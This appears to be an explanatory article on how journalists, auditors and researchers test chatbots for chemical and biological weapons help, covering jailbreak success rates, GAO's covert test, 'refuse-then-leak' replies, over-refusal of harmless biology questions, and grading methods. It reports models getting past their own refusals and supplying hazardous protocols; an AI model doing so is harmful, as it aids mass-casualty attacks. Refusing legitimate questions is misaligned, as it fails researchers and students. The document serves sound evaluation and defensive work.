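# Public tests of whether chatbots give chemical or biological weapons information: how they are run, judged and used

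## What these demonstrations are

Since 2023, journalists, academics, policy groups and government auditors have asked commercial chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini about chemical and biological weapons and published the results. A demonstration is a test of this kind, in which the tester asks hazardous questions and shows the result to the public or to policymakers. Testers usually work by red-teaming, which means they act as someone who wants to misuse the system and see how far they get.

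Demonstrations vary widely in scale and in who asks the questions. In NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), reporters collected hundreds of responses from four OpenAI models. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) draws on more than a dozen conversations that scientists had with several companies' products and then gave to the newspaper. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, describes its own covert test in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GAO asked about explosives and attacks on the power grid, not chemical or biological weapons, but used the same method.

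### Evaluations, benchmarks and experiments

Several other sorts of test look like demonstrations and answer different questions.

A company evaluates a model before release to decide what protection it needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, sets a threshold called "High", which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI bases its judgment partly on four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. On 322 virology questions, Astra scored about 56%, against an estimated 31% for an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI also calculates a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because a model that declines a question may well know the answer. On 60 questions about hands-on know-how, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. In a demonstration, the same refusals would count as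 safe behavior, because the demonstrator is measuring what a user can get from the product rather than what the model can do.

A "High" rating is also mainly a precaution. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 that rating in 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, scored in a fixed way, that researchers apply to many models. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 prompts about protein design, in matched sets of three that kept the task the same and changed only the biological risk of the target. They gave each prompt to 19 models five times, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A benchmark like this produces a rate and a rough estimate of how much that rate varies between attempts. A demonstration more often shows that something happened at least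 once, which proves that it can happen but gives little information about how often it does.

A controlled experiment tests what people can do with a chatbot's help. Researchers give some participants a chatbot and comparable participants only the internet, then measure what each group achieves. In the randomized trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of novices with chatbots and 6.6% of those without completed a laboratory workflow.

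### How hazardous knowledge reaches a user

Each chatbot runs on a large language model. Developers train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve the predictions. Sandbrink (2023) points out in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that this text includes scientific documents and discussion forums. Much of the relevant biology is dual-use, meaning that the same facts serve vaccine research and misuse, so a model can learn a good part of what misuse requires without being trained on a weapons manual.

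In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model's hazardous knowledge depends on its training text. They trained several models of the same size from scratch, some on a full collection of documents and others on a version without material containing dual-use biology terms. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did poorly on harmless questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, but their general abilities did not suffer. However, they could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the conversation, as a web search tool would, so a chatbot with access to search can give answers it did not learn in training. OpenAI applied a similar filter to the training data of its gpt-oss models.

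Safeguards are anything that stops a product from giving dangerous help. Companies train the model to refuse, run separate filters that read questions or answers and block dangerous ones, and suspend the accounts of users who keep trying. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a rare view of these layers one at a time. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested the model with OpenAI's filters switched off, and for some tests used a variant that also lacked the trained refusals. On one hazardous design task, the ordinary model refused, while the variant scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. After the model's limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards. The product refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best performers on that test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

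Stricter safeguards lead to more over-refusal, where a product turns down a legitimate question because it resembles a dangerous one, but looser safeguards leave room for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a product ignore its safeguards. In GAO's test, each of the four products at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account, and the auditors got past all of these measures with common techniques.

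The safeguards a user meets depend on the access path, which may be an app, a programming interface, an older version or a downloaded copy. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but the copy does not include the filters, which run on the company's computers. The copy does keep its trained tendency to refuse, though users can remove this with further training. O'Brien and colleagues note that existing protections against such tampering consistently fail within several hundred training steps.

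A statement that "Claude refused" or "ChatGPT answered" is incomplete unless it includes the version and how it was accessed, because the same product name can refer to different versions. In August 2026 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while its coding product, Codex, kept using the July version under the same name. The New York Times found that Claude refused certain questions about an agricultural threat and offered to switch to a previous version, which then answered in detail. Anthropic told the newspaper that this was deliberate, since older models are less likely to provide harmful information. Weidener and colleagues attribute the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models to the access path rather than the weights, because nearly all the refusals had the same classification and followed a few stock templates. That is a reasonable guess, although a model can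 also learn stock refusals in training.

### Four claims

A report that a chatbot gave out weapons information may be making any of these claims, or all of them:

1. The product answered.
2. The answer was correct.
3. The answer was not easily found elsewhere.
4. The answer would help someone cause harm.

A tester needs a complete transcript, with the version, date and access path, to show that a product answered. The usual term for this is compliance, which means that the product answered all or part of the hazardous question, correctly or not. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge and then help when a prompt fell in the riskiest category, a pattern that a simple count of refusals misses. The New York Times describes a conversation in which ChatGPT declined a calculation as too easy to repurpose for harm, then carried out a version of it.

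A transcript alone doesn't show whether the chatbot's answer is correct. Chatbots write fluently even when they are wrong, so someone who knows the field has to read the answer. Even then, the expert can judge only the text, since no responsible tester will follow a weapons recipe to see whether it works. The verdict can also be mixed. One scientist asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol for making a dangerous virus and got 8,000 words of instructions. He told The New York Times that they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

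Whether the answer was easy to find elsewhere is a question about marginal risk, the risk that a product adds to what search engines, libraries and rival products already pose, and answering it requires a comparison. Google told The New York Times that its own biologists had judged the Gemini conversations to contain only public and harmless information, and GAO conceded that the information in its test "wasn't new". GAO argued that the products turned this information into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. Testing that claim also requires a comparison, with someone of similar skill doing the same work by other means. In 2023 Sandbrink left open whether chatbots taught dual-use topics better than search engines did, but he explained that they might do so by combining many sources, pitching the explanation at a beginner and raising points that the user did not know to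 ask about.

A claim that a chatbot's answer would help someone cause harm is a claim about uplift, which is how much more a person can accomplish with a chatbot than without one. The best evidence comes from watching people attempt tasks. Expert opinion can be used instead, but experts have to guess how much of the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Sandbrink distinguishes the muscle memory of handling laboratory equipment, which a chatbot can hardly supply, from undocumented tweaks to a procedure, which it might.

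It also matters who is using the chatbot. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist who spoke to The New York Times, doubted that an amateur could build a virus from a chatbot's instructions and worried instead about experienced people. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, also thought some of the transcripts could help skilled biologists refine a plan. OpenAI's "High" threshold, however, is about novices. A demonstration in which an expert asks the questions is weak evidence about novices, because the expert knows what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong.

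### Who runs the tests, and what they can see

Journalists use the products much as any customer would, which is useful because a member of the public could probably obtain the same information. But they cannot see why a product refused, whether a filter or the model itself refused, or whether the company noticed them. Few can judge the science, so The New York Times showed its transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. The newspaper also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is relevant to readers but does not change what the transcripts contain.

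Most academics are outsiders too. They have more room to set out a method and repeat a question, and they often use programming interfaces, as Weidener and colleagues did. This makes large tests practical, but the tests differ somewhat from what an ordinary user of the app would encounter.

Advocacy groups that run their own tests have no more access to a chatbot than a newspaper does, and sometimes they only comment after someone else's result is published. AI Now, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, ran no test of its own when NBC News published its result. Its co-executive director, Sarah Meyers West, cited the NBC result as a reason for robust testing before release and argued that companies should not escape outside scrutiny. Comments like hers show how people use a demonstration but add no evidence to it.

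Government auditors can put more work into checking. GAO read the answers and also tested the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. But because it worked covertly, it too saw only what a user sees. GAO named the four products but reported their results as Platform A to Platform D, so readers cannot tell which results belong to which product.

Experts whom companies hire see much more but can disclose less. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot before its release, and it gave him a plan for an attack that included points he had not thought to ask about. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product. The company later added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient, but outsiders cannot check his account or the safeguards. SecureBio had more freedom when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept control of its methods and published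 its results, and OpenAI advised it on how to draw out the model's full ability.

Unlike these testers, the company can see what real users ask. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons after summer 2025, some of them received step-by-step guides, and OpenAI suspended the accounts.

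### The MIT classroom exercise

The early model for public tests of this kind was a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a course called "Safeguarding the Future". Students without a scientific background had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate training in science sat out. Each group had one computer for using the chatbots, which included GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open-source models. The participants already knew something about the topic because they had heard experts talk about biological risk.

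At the end of the hour, each group reported what it had found. Between them, the chatbots had suggested four viruses as potential pandemic agents, explained in outline how scientists produce such viruses, pointed to published protocols, and answered questions about obtaining materials and expertise. Two groups met occasional refusals, which they got past with jailbreaks they had found online, and the third met none.

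Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. They called for outside evaluation of models before release, screening of all synthetic DNA orders, and removal of the most dangerous publications from training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested an idea similar to the last proposal two years later. Weidener and colleagues call the Soice paper the canonical motivation for filters tuned to biosecurity. Its senior author, Kevin Esvelt, also helped prepare the box of test tubes that a colleague took to a White House meeting in 2023.

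The exercise is thin evidence, and Soice and colleagues acknowledged many of its limits. They called it a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records or repeated prompts, and they based the paper on the groups' own reports. This fairly supports the claim that the chatbots answered. They judged that the protocols were the ones an expert would have picked, but found that the chatbots left out an important technical requirement for one of the viruses. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic, which they attributed mainly to limited public knowledge about suitable viruses.

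The exercise could not show how much of the reported information the students would have found without the chatbots. Sandbrink pointed out in the same year that it had no comparison group looking for the same information on the internet. The participants were also free to use search engines on their own devices during the hour. A fourth group with a search engine and no chatbot would have been easy to add.

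## Choosing the products, the questions and the conditions

The MIT class kept no detailed records and repeated no prompts, so nobody can now work out how often the chatbots refused. Testers make the decisions that cause such gaps before they ask the first question. A reader who knows what to check can often tell from the published result which of these decisions were mistakes.

### Products and versions

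A tester can pick products because many people use them, because they are capable, or because their safeguards are weak. Testing popular products shows what the public is most likely to encounter, and usage figures make the choice easy to defend. But someone planning harm can pick whichever product refuses least, which may have few users. One reason to test the most capable models is that a weak model may answer every hazardous question but get them all wrong. Testing the products with the weakest safeguards finds the worst case, but a headline about "chatbots" then presents that case as typical.

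The tester should fix any rule for choosing the products before starting, and publish it. If someone tries twelve products and writes about only the three that answered, readers will take the result as a finding about chatbots in general, although it applies only to those three. A list of products with no reason given for the selection is a warning sign.

Models launched together under related names can have different protections, which is one more reason to record the exact version. When OpenAI launched the GPT-5 family in 2025, it activated its extra biological and chemical safeguards for one member, gpt-5-thinking.

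Versions also go out of date before a test is published. Google responded to the GAO test by saying that the auditors had used earlier models, according to Mascaro (2026), *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, a story for the Associated Press. Almost any company can make this objection to almost any demonstration. A tester can largely answer it by putting a few of the same questions to the current version in the week before publication.

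### The access path

Testing through the app shows what an ordinary customer gets, including the company's filters and the risk of a suspended account. It is slow, though, and the tester gives up some control because an app can add hidden instructions, remember earlier conversations or switch to a different model partway through. A programming interface lets the tester name an exact version, hold the settings constant and ask hundreds of questions in an afternoon, but the results apply only to the interface.

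Of the routes, only downloading the weights gives testers a copy that never changes, so anyone can repeat the test years later. The company's filters don't come with the copy, so the results reveal little about its online service, but they still matter in their own right. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites an estimate from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment commissioned by the British government, that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

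Like SecureBio, a few government testers can examine models without their safeguards. CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to versions with all guardrails removed, prototypes of its safeguard systems and its internal monitoring models. Unlike journalists, testers with that access can find out whether a model that refuses a question has the knowledge to answer it.

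When testers choose a poor way to access a chatbot, the headline usually names a consumer app but the figures come from a programming interface or a downloaded model.

### Direct questions or attempts to get past the safeguards

Asking directly shows how a chatbot responds to someone who simply types the question. The test is easy to repeat and needs no special skill. But companies have prepared most thoroughly for direct questions, so refusals are weak evidence that the safeguards would stop someone determined.

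Testers who want to know what determined users could obtain have to try to get past the safeguards, either with a fixed jailbreak or by improvising. Testers use a fixed jailbreak unchanged in every attempt, so they can count the attempts and compare products. But the result is out of date once a company blocks that jailbreak, and a product that resists one jailbreak may fail against another. Improvising, where the tester reacts to each refusal, is closer to what a real attacker would do, but the result depends on the tester's skill and patience, and every conversation is different.

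If a tester develops a jailbreak on one company's model and then tries it on four others, the first company will probably look worst, because the tester put all the effort into its product. To compare products more fairly, the tester can spend the same number of hours on each, or start from jailbreaks that weren't tuned to any of them.

Testers should publish whether they asked plainly or worked for hours, and how many approaches failed first. Reporting only that "the chatbot gave instructions" doesn't distinguish between these cases, which call for different responses. If a plain question works, the company's safeguards failed to stop even a direct request, whereas if success takes a day, the company learns how much effort an attacker needs to get past them.

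### How many times to ask

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. A single answer doesn't show how often a product complies, because a tester who keeps asking until it does ends up with the same transcript whether it complies half the time or one time in a thousand. If it complies one time in a thousand, a tester who asks 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

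For the worst hazards, the possibility of a harmful answer may be enough to worry about, since an attacker can also keep asking. How often the chatbot gives one still matters, because that determines how long the attacker has to keep trying, and so how many chances the company has to notice and close the account.

The opposite result, a run of refusals with no answer at all, is also easy to over-read. Suppose the true compliance rate is *p* and the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that all *n* attempts end in refusal is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

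(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attempts, all refused | True compliance rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The approximation is slightly too high for small samples (the exact figure for 20 attempts is 13.9%), but it is accurate enough for judging a newspaper report. A product that gives the information in one attempt out of ten will still refuse 20 times in a row in about one test out of eight.

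The formula assumes independent attempts, and testers often break that assumption. Twenty questions in one conversation give less information than 20 separate conversations, because earlier refusals in a conversation tend to make later ones more likely. Asking one question 20 times measures how much the product's answers to that question vary, while asking 20 different questions once each measures how it handles the topic. A good design does some of each. Combining them in one total hides how many attempts were of each kind.

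When a product sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, the uncertainty in its measured answer rate shrinks slowly as attempts increase. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way after 100 attempts and about 5 points after 400. Readers can't judge a percentage without the number of attempts, and leaving out that number is probably the most common fault in published demonstrations.

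### Harmless control questions

A control question is a harmless question that resembles the hazardous ones in vocabulary, length and difficulty. It shows whether a product's refusals are related to danger. A product that blocks every sentence containing the word "virus" could get a perfect score on a test made up only of hazardous questions, but a nurse or a biology student would find it useless. Companies know this, which gives them a reason to refuse less. The Decoder, again citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

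Suppose two products each refuse 19 of 20 hazardous questions, but the first refuses one of 20 harmless control questions and the second refuses 14. A report on the hazardous questions alone would make them look equally safe, although the second refuses most biology questions, including harmless ones. SecureBio's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, on risky prompts refused and safe prompts answered, are therefore more useful together than either would be alone.

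Control questions can also reveal that a model lacks basic knowledge. If a small model can't explain how a routine vaccine trial works, its safeguards may not be why it fails to explain something dangerous.

The control questions must be harmless but close to what a product should refuse. Every product will explain how to bake bread, so a question about bread doesn't test for over-refusal. The matched prompts that Weidener and colleagues used are close enough, and a journalist with an expert's help could write ten matched pairs in a day.

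In a test that uses a jailbreak, each question should go in both with and without it, which makes four combinations.

| | Asked plainly | Asked with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous question** | Shows whether the safeguards work against someone who simply asks | Shows whether the jailbreak defeats them |
| **Harmless control** | Shows over-refusal | Shows whether the jailbreak itself causes refusals or garbled answers |

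Testers tend to publish only the result for the dangerous question with the jailbreak (top right). Without the result for the same question asked plainly (top left), a reader can't tell whether the jailbreak made a difference, because the product might have answered anyway. When a product refuses, the result for a harmless question with the same jailbreak (bottom right) helps explain why. The danger in the question may have triggered the refusal, or the product may reject any question that uses that jailbreak, in which case a different jailbreak might well succeed.

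### What to log

The log of each attempt should include the transcript, date, version, access path and type of account, as well as whether web search and memory were switched on and whether the conversation was new. Testers should log refusals and failed approaches as well as successes, because without them nobody can calculate a success rate. They should also write down in advance what will count as an attempt and what will count as compliance, because people who decide this after reading the replies tend to choose definitions that make a better story.

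Testers have to keep their log outside the product. The day after GAO's auditors finished testing, two of the companies deleted parts of the chat histories, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post that summarizes the full GAO report. GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

A good log is most useful when a company disputes the result. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO withheld specific results and model information from the public but shared its findings with the companies on request. Mascaro reports that Anthropic nevertheless told GAO it could not verify the findings. The company did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Readers cannot settle such a disagreement and can only note whether the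 tester gave the company enough information to check the result.

### NBC News, October 2025

NBC News tested one jailbreak on four OpenAI models: o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The reporters then tried it on GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, and on the latest major versions of four rival models.

| Model | How a user could reach it | Attempts | Compliance |
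|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free download | 250 for the two together | 97.2% (243) |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT, as an older option | Not given | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, after reaching a usage limit | Not given | 49% |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT, as the main model | 20 | 0% |
| Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok | Not stated | Not given | 0% |

The best part of NBC News's design is that it included GPT-5-mini. NBC News noticed that ChatGPT switched to this smaller model once a free user had sent 10 messages in five hours, or a paying Plus user 160 in three hours. Anyone who used up their allowance could therefore reach a model that complied about half the time. A tester who tried only the main model would have recorded 20 refusals and missed this.

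The jailbreak nearly always worked on the two open-weight models. It succeeded in 243 of 250 attempts, so the underlying rate for the two combined probably lies between 94% and 99%. If the reporters split the attempts evenly, all seven failures could have come from one model, in which case the jailbreak worked 94% of the time on that model and 100% on the other.

The figures for the two mini models are harder to use because NBC News published percentages without the number of attempts. GPT-5-mini's rate of 49% must come from at least 35 attempts (17 successes in 35 rounds to 49%), but the other model's 93% could come from as few as 14. If the reporters made only 35 attempts on GPT-5-mini, its true rate could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds. With 500 attempts, it would be between 45% and 53%. The gap between the two models is probably real in either case, but its size is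 unknown.

GPT-5's 20 refusals are consistent with a true compliance rate of up to about 15%. That is still far below the rate for GPT-5-mini, so the test supports the conclusion that GPT-5 resisted this jailbreak much better. It doesn't show that GPT-5 was immune, and NBC News was careful to write only that the model did not appear to be susceptible.

The results for the rival products are the weakest part of the NBC News test. NBC News asked them a series of questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and reported that all four declined, but didn't say how many questions it asked. If it asked each product only three, the refusals would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a product answering up to 63% of such questions. Judging by the order of their account, the reporters also seem to have found the jailbreak on OpenAI's models first, which would tilt the comparison against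 OpenAI. The refusals therefore show that this jailbreak did not carry over easily to other companies' products, but not that those products were safer in general.

NBC News reported no control questions and no rates by topic. Its hazardous questions ranged from napalm and homemade explosives to biological weapons and nuclear bombs, and a model might well respond to these differently. Readers can't work out a rate for biological weapons alone from the totals.

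The headline said that "ChatGPT safety systems" could be bypassed. Two of the four models that failed were not part of ChatGPT, and GPT-5, the main ChatGPT model, kept refusing. The article explains this, but such details are often lost when others repeat a result. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238*, an entry in a public catalogue of reported AI harms, names the four models that failed but omits their failure rates and GPT-5's refusals. It also describes the jailbreak as publicly documented. NBC News had written only that people have documented thousands of jailbreaks, and it withheld the one it used because it still appeared to work on several of the models.

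The reporters sent their findings to OpenAI after the company invited people to submit vulnerabilities in August. A spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm violates OpenAI's usage policies, that the company constantly refines its models to address such risks, and that it regularly holds events like the August one to make its chatbots harder to break. NBC News added that OpenAI might ban users who keep asking such questions. The reply, as the article reports it, does not dispute the figures. A ban also would not address the highest rate in the table, because OpenAI cannot ban someone from a model running on that person's own computer.

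### The GAO covert test, released November 2026

GAO's test differs from NBC's in almost every design choice. The auditors ran one long, improvised attempt on each product instead of many short ones with a fixed jailbreak. They tested in spring 2026, and GAO released the report, dated October 16, on November 18. The aim was mass casualties in the explosives scenario and economic harm in the power-grid scenario.

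For its report *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO used usage statistics to identify the four most-used platforms as of April 2026: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and gave each platform a random letter from A to D for reporting the results. Choosing by usage made it harder to accuse the auditors of seeking out a weak product, but it also excluded open-weight models, which had complied most often in NBC News's tests.

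Brinsa describes the procedure in more detail. The auditors used individual subscriber accounts and undercover identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began on free accounts and later paid for three of the four products to get higher usage limits. They first tried prewritten prompts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the research organization MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four products. The auditors then improvised follow-up questions based on the replies. GAO had decided in advance to end each test when the product gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

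The auditors succeeded in all four tests, each in less than 12 hours, although every product's safeguards triggered at some point. The failed opening prompts partly serve as a plain-question baseline, because they show that the safeguards worked against known inputs and that the auditors succeeded by improvising. The time limit is also a strength, because it set the same maximum effort for each product and would have let GAO report any failure. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

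Each of these tests counts as one attempt, however many prompts it took. The companies' replies show that this choice of unit matters a great deal. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and counted three that fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of less than 1%. Kevin Walsh, who led the work at GAO, described a similar conversation with a company he did not name. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), that company reviewed more than 300 prompts and classed roughly a third of the results as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful. That breakdown leaves almost no room for harmful answers, but Walsh said the auditors still got what they were looking for.

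Both ways of counting can be accurate. If each response had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a user who collected 325 responses would have a 96% chance of getting at least one harmful one. Responses in real conversations are not independent, since a skilled tester builds on whatever worked, so the per-response rate is even less informative about the outcome. A test of whether a persistent user will succeed should count whole conversations or whole campaigns. The per-response rate is more relevant to a company measuring how often its filter fails.

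All four attempts succeeded. If the four products were equally easy to get past, and the true success rate were below about 47%, four successes in four attempts would happen less than one time in twenty. Though the sample is small, the test is therefore fair evidence that a patient person with some knowledge of common techniques had a good chance of getting something from a leading chatbot in spring 2026. It is much weaker evidence about any single product. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the coverage in 11 outlets, notes that GAO itself called the sample not statistically significant, and that the outlets varied in how much they reported of this and the report's other caveats.

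The test results couldn't be used to rank the products, even if GAO had published their names. Platforms A and B faced the explosives scenario, and C and D faced the grid scenario. If A had taken longer than C, the reason might have been the product or the scenario, and the data couldn't show which because no product was tested on both. Random assignment usually deals with this problem by averaging over many cases, but this test had only four products. There are only six ways to divide them evenly between two scenarios, and the draw could assign both of the stricter products to the same one. The random draw did stop the auditors from choosing, even unconsciously, which company got the easier task.

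Comparing the two products within a scenario avoids that problem, but the sample is too small to rank them reliably. Suppose one product gives way in 90% of such tests and the other in 50%, a very large difference. Testing each once would put them in the right order 45% of the time, in the wrong order 5% of the time, and tied 50% of the time. GAO's result was a tie in both scenarios. If both products gave way 50% of the time, a single test of each would still make one look better in half of such comparisons.

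A smaller difference takes far more work to detect. To reliably distinguish a product that gives the information in 50% of attempts from one that gives it in 70%, a tester needs about 93 independent attempts on each. At several hours per attempt, no audit office would do this by hand. FedScoop reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models, and the numbers support Anthropic on the question of ranking.

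## Checking the answers and deciding what to publish

GAO ended each test once a product gave potentially feasible information, so someone had to read the replies and decide what was feasible. Every demonstration depends on a judgment like this, and others can check it only if the tester publishes enough detail.

### What to score

Because "dangerous" is too vague to score, a judge can ask whether the chatbot answered (compliance), whether the answer is true (accuracy), whether it includes every necessary step (completeness) and whether it is detailed enough to act on (specificity). Usefulness depends on the reader, so it needs separate scores for novices and experts.

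Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to tune a piano. It confidently gives ten steps, telling the person to start at the lowest note, turn each pin until the note sounds right, and work up to the highest.

| Scale | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | High | The chatbot answered with no refusal or warning |
| Accuracy | Low | Tuners normally begin near the middle of the keyboard, from a reference pitch |
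| Completeness | Low | Most notes have two or three strings, and the answer omits silencing the others while adjusting one |
| Specificity | Low | "Until it sounds right" gives no pitch and no way to check |
| Usefulness to a novice | Low | The piano would probably end up worse |
| Usefulness to an expert | Low | A tuner already knows more than this |

A tester who recorded only compliance would report that the chatbot teaches people to tune pianos.

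The scores can also be reversed. A professional tuner whose strings keep slipping might ask one narrow question, and the chatbot might advise calling a technician and then correctly name the likely cause. That partial answer would be useless to a beginner but could be exactly what the tuner needed.

Published scoring schemes cover only some of these scales. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) sorts answers into four levels: refusal, general concepts, relevant details or some of the steps, and a complete workflow. The levels measure how specific and complete an answer is but, as the paper states, not whether the information is correct or would work.

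*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models and scored the severity of each answer out of 100. The score covers completeness, practicality, how easily someone could get the resources, and how far the answer goes beyond public sources, but it has no separate component for accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 44% of a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions right, when guessing would give 25%, while GPT-5.5 got 79.5%. Yet their average severity scores were almost the same, at 69.6 and 72.8. The severity questions may have been easy enough for both models, or the automated judge may have given high marks to answers that looked complete, whether or not they were right.

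### Warnings followed by answers

A yes-or-no score requires evaluators to decide which answers count as "yes", and the result can depend heavily on that choice. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Qwen 3.7 Max gave relevant details or more in 64% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 49%. If only a complete workflow counts, the rates fall to 4% for Qwen and 5.8% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek does slightly worse by that standard, but the gap is too small to mean much.

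The compliance scale that Weidener and colleagues used has five steps: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. On the prompts with the riskiest targets, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview complied fully 16% of the time and partially 64% of the time. A yes-or-no score could put its compliance at 16% or at about 80%, depending on where the partial answers go. (The prompts presented the work as legitimate research, so partial help was not necessarily a failure.)

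Partial answers are especially easy to miss when they follow a warning. Zhu and colleagues use the term "refuse-then-leak" for replies in which the model declines, or lectures the user about safety, and then supplies the details anyway. They score such a reply only on what it discloses.

Many automated tests look for refusal phrases near the start of a reply instead. The filter that Jin and colleagues used for their severity questions scanned the first 500 characters and stopped at the first match. It would therefore count a reply as a refusal if the model declined in the first sentence but answered the question later. Weidener and colleagues used a similar filter for one part of their test, but they compared it with a panel of judges on 150 replies. The two agreed on 97% of them, and in all four disagreements the filter had missed a hedged refusal. This suggests the filter was reliable on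 their data, but such a filter could still misclassify replies from a model that often refuses and then gives the information anyway.

The same problem arises in conversations, where a judge who sees only the first reply can record a refusal and miss what the model provides later. In one conversation described by Jin and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the opening request in 20 characters but was supplying a complete laboratory protocol by the fifth round.

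### Who does the judging

It is cheapest to have the tester judge the answers. Testers can usually tell whether the chatbot complied, as can anyone who follows the conversation, but judging accuracy usually takes a specialist. Testers also want to have found something, which makes it harder for someone who has spent three days getting past a chatbot's safeguards to conclude that the answer was worthless.

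Specialists can spot errors, but they don't always agree on how serious an answer is. Jin and colleagues had three experts in chemical and biological safety score the same 50 answers without telling them which model wrote each one. The experts' averages were 46, 44 and 36 out of 100. The expert with the lowest average scored in steps of five and never used the top of the scale. A tester using only that expert would have reported a noticeably milder result from the same answers.

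Experts may also fill in gaps without noticing, because someone who has done a step many times knows what a vague instruction must mean and may not see that a beginner would be stuck there. Expertise is also narrow, so a virologist who can judge instructions for growing a virus may know little about how anyone would spread it.

A rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each item earns, makes experts' scoring more consistent. But a complete rubric for a weapons question is close to a recipe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers safety tests of an AI model called Beam. A firm called Nemesys Insights wrote a rubric for it with two outside specialists and took steps to keep the rubric from becoming a hazard. One specialist then scored every participant's plan. The research organization RAND found in its study of attack planning that even a careful rubric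 can go wrong.

Automated graders make large tests practical. Weidener and colleagues had more than 13,000 responses to classify, more than any specialist would read. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used one of its own models to grade long answers for accuracy against rubrics it wrote with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The company compared the grades with those of a trusted expert, then adjusted the rubric and the grader. This check is sensible, but a grader adjusted to match one expert also repeats that expert's oversights.

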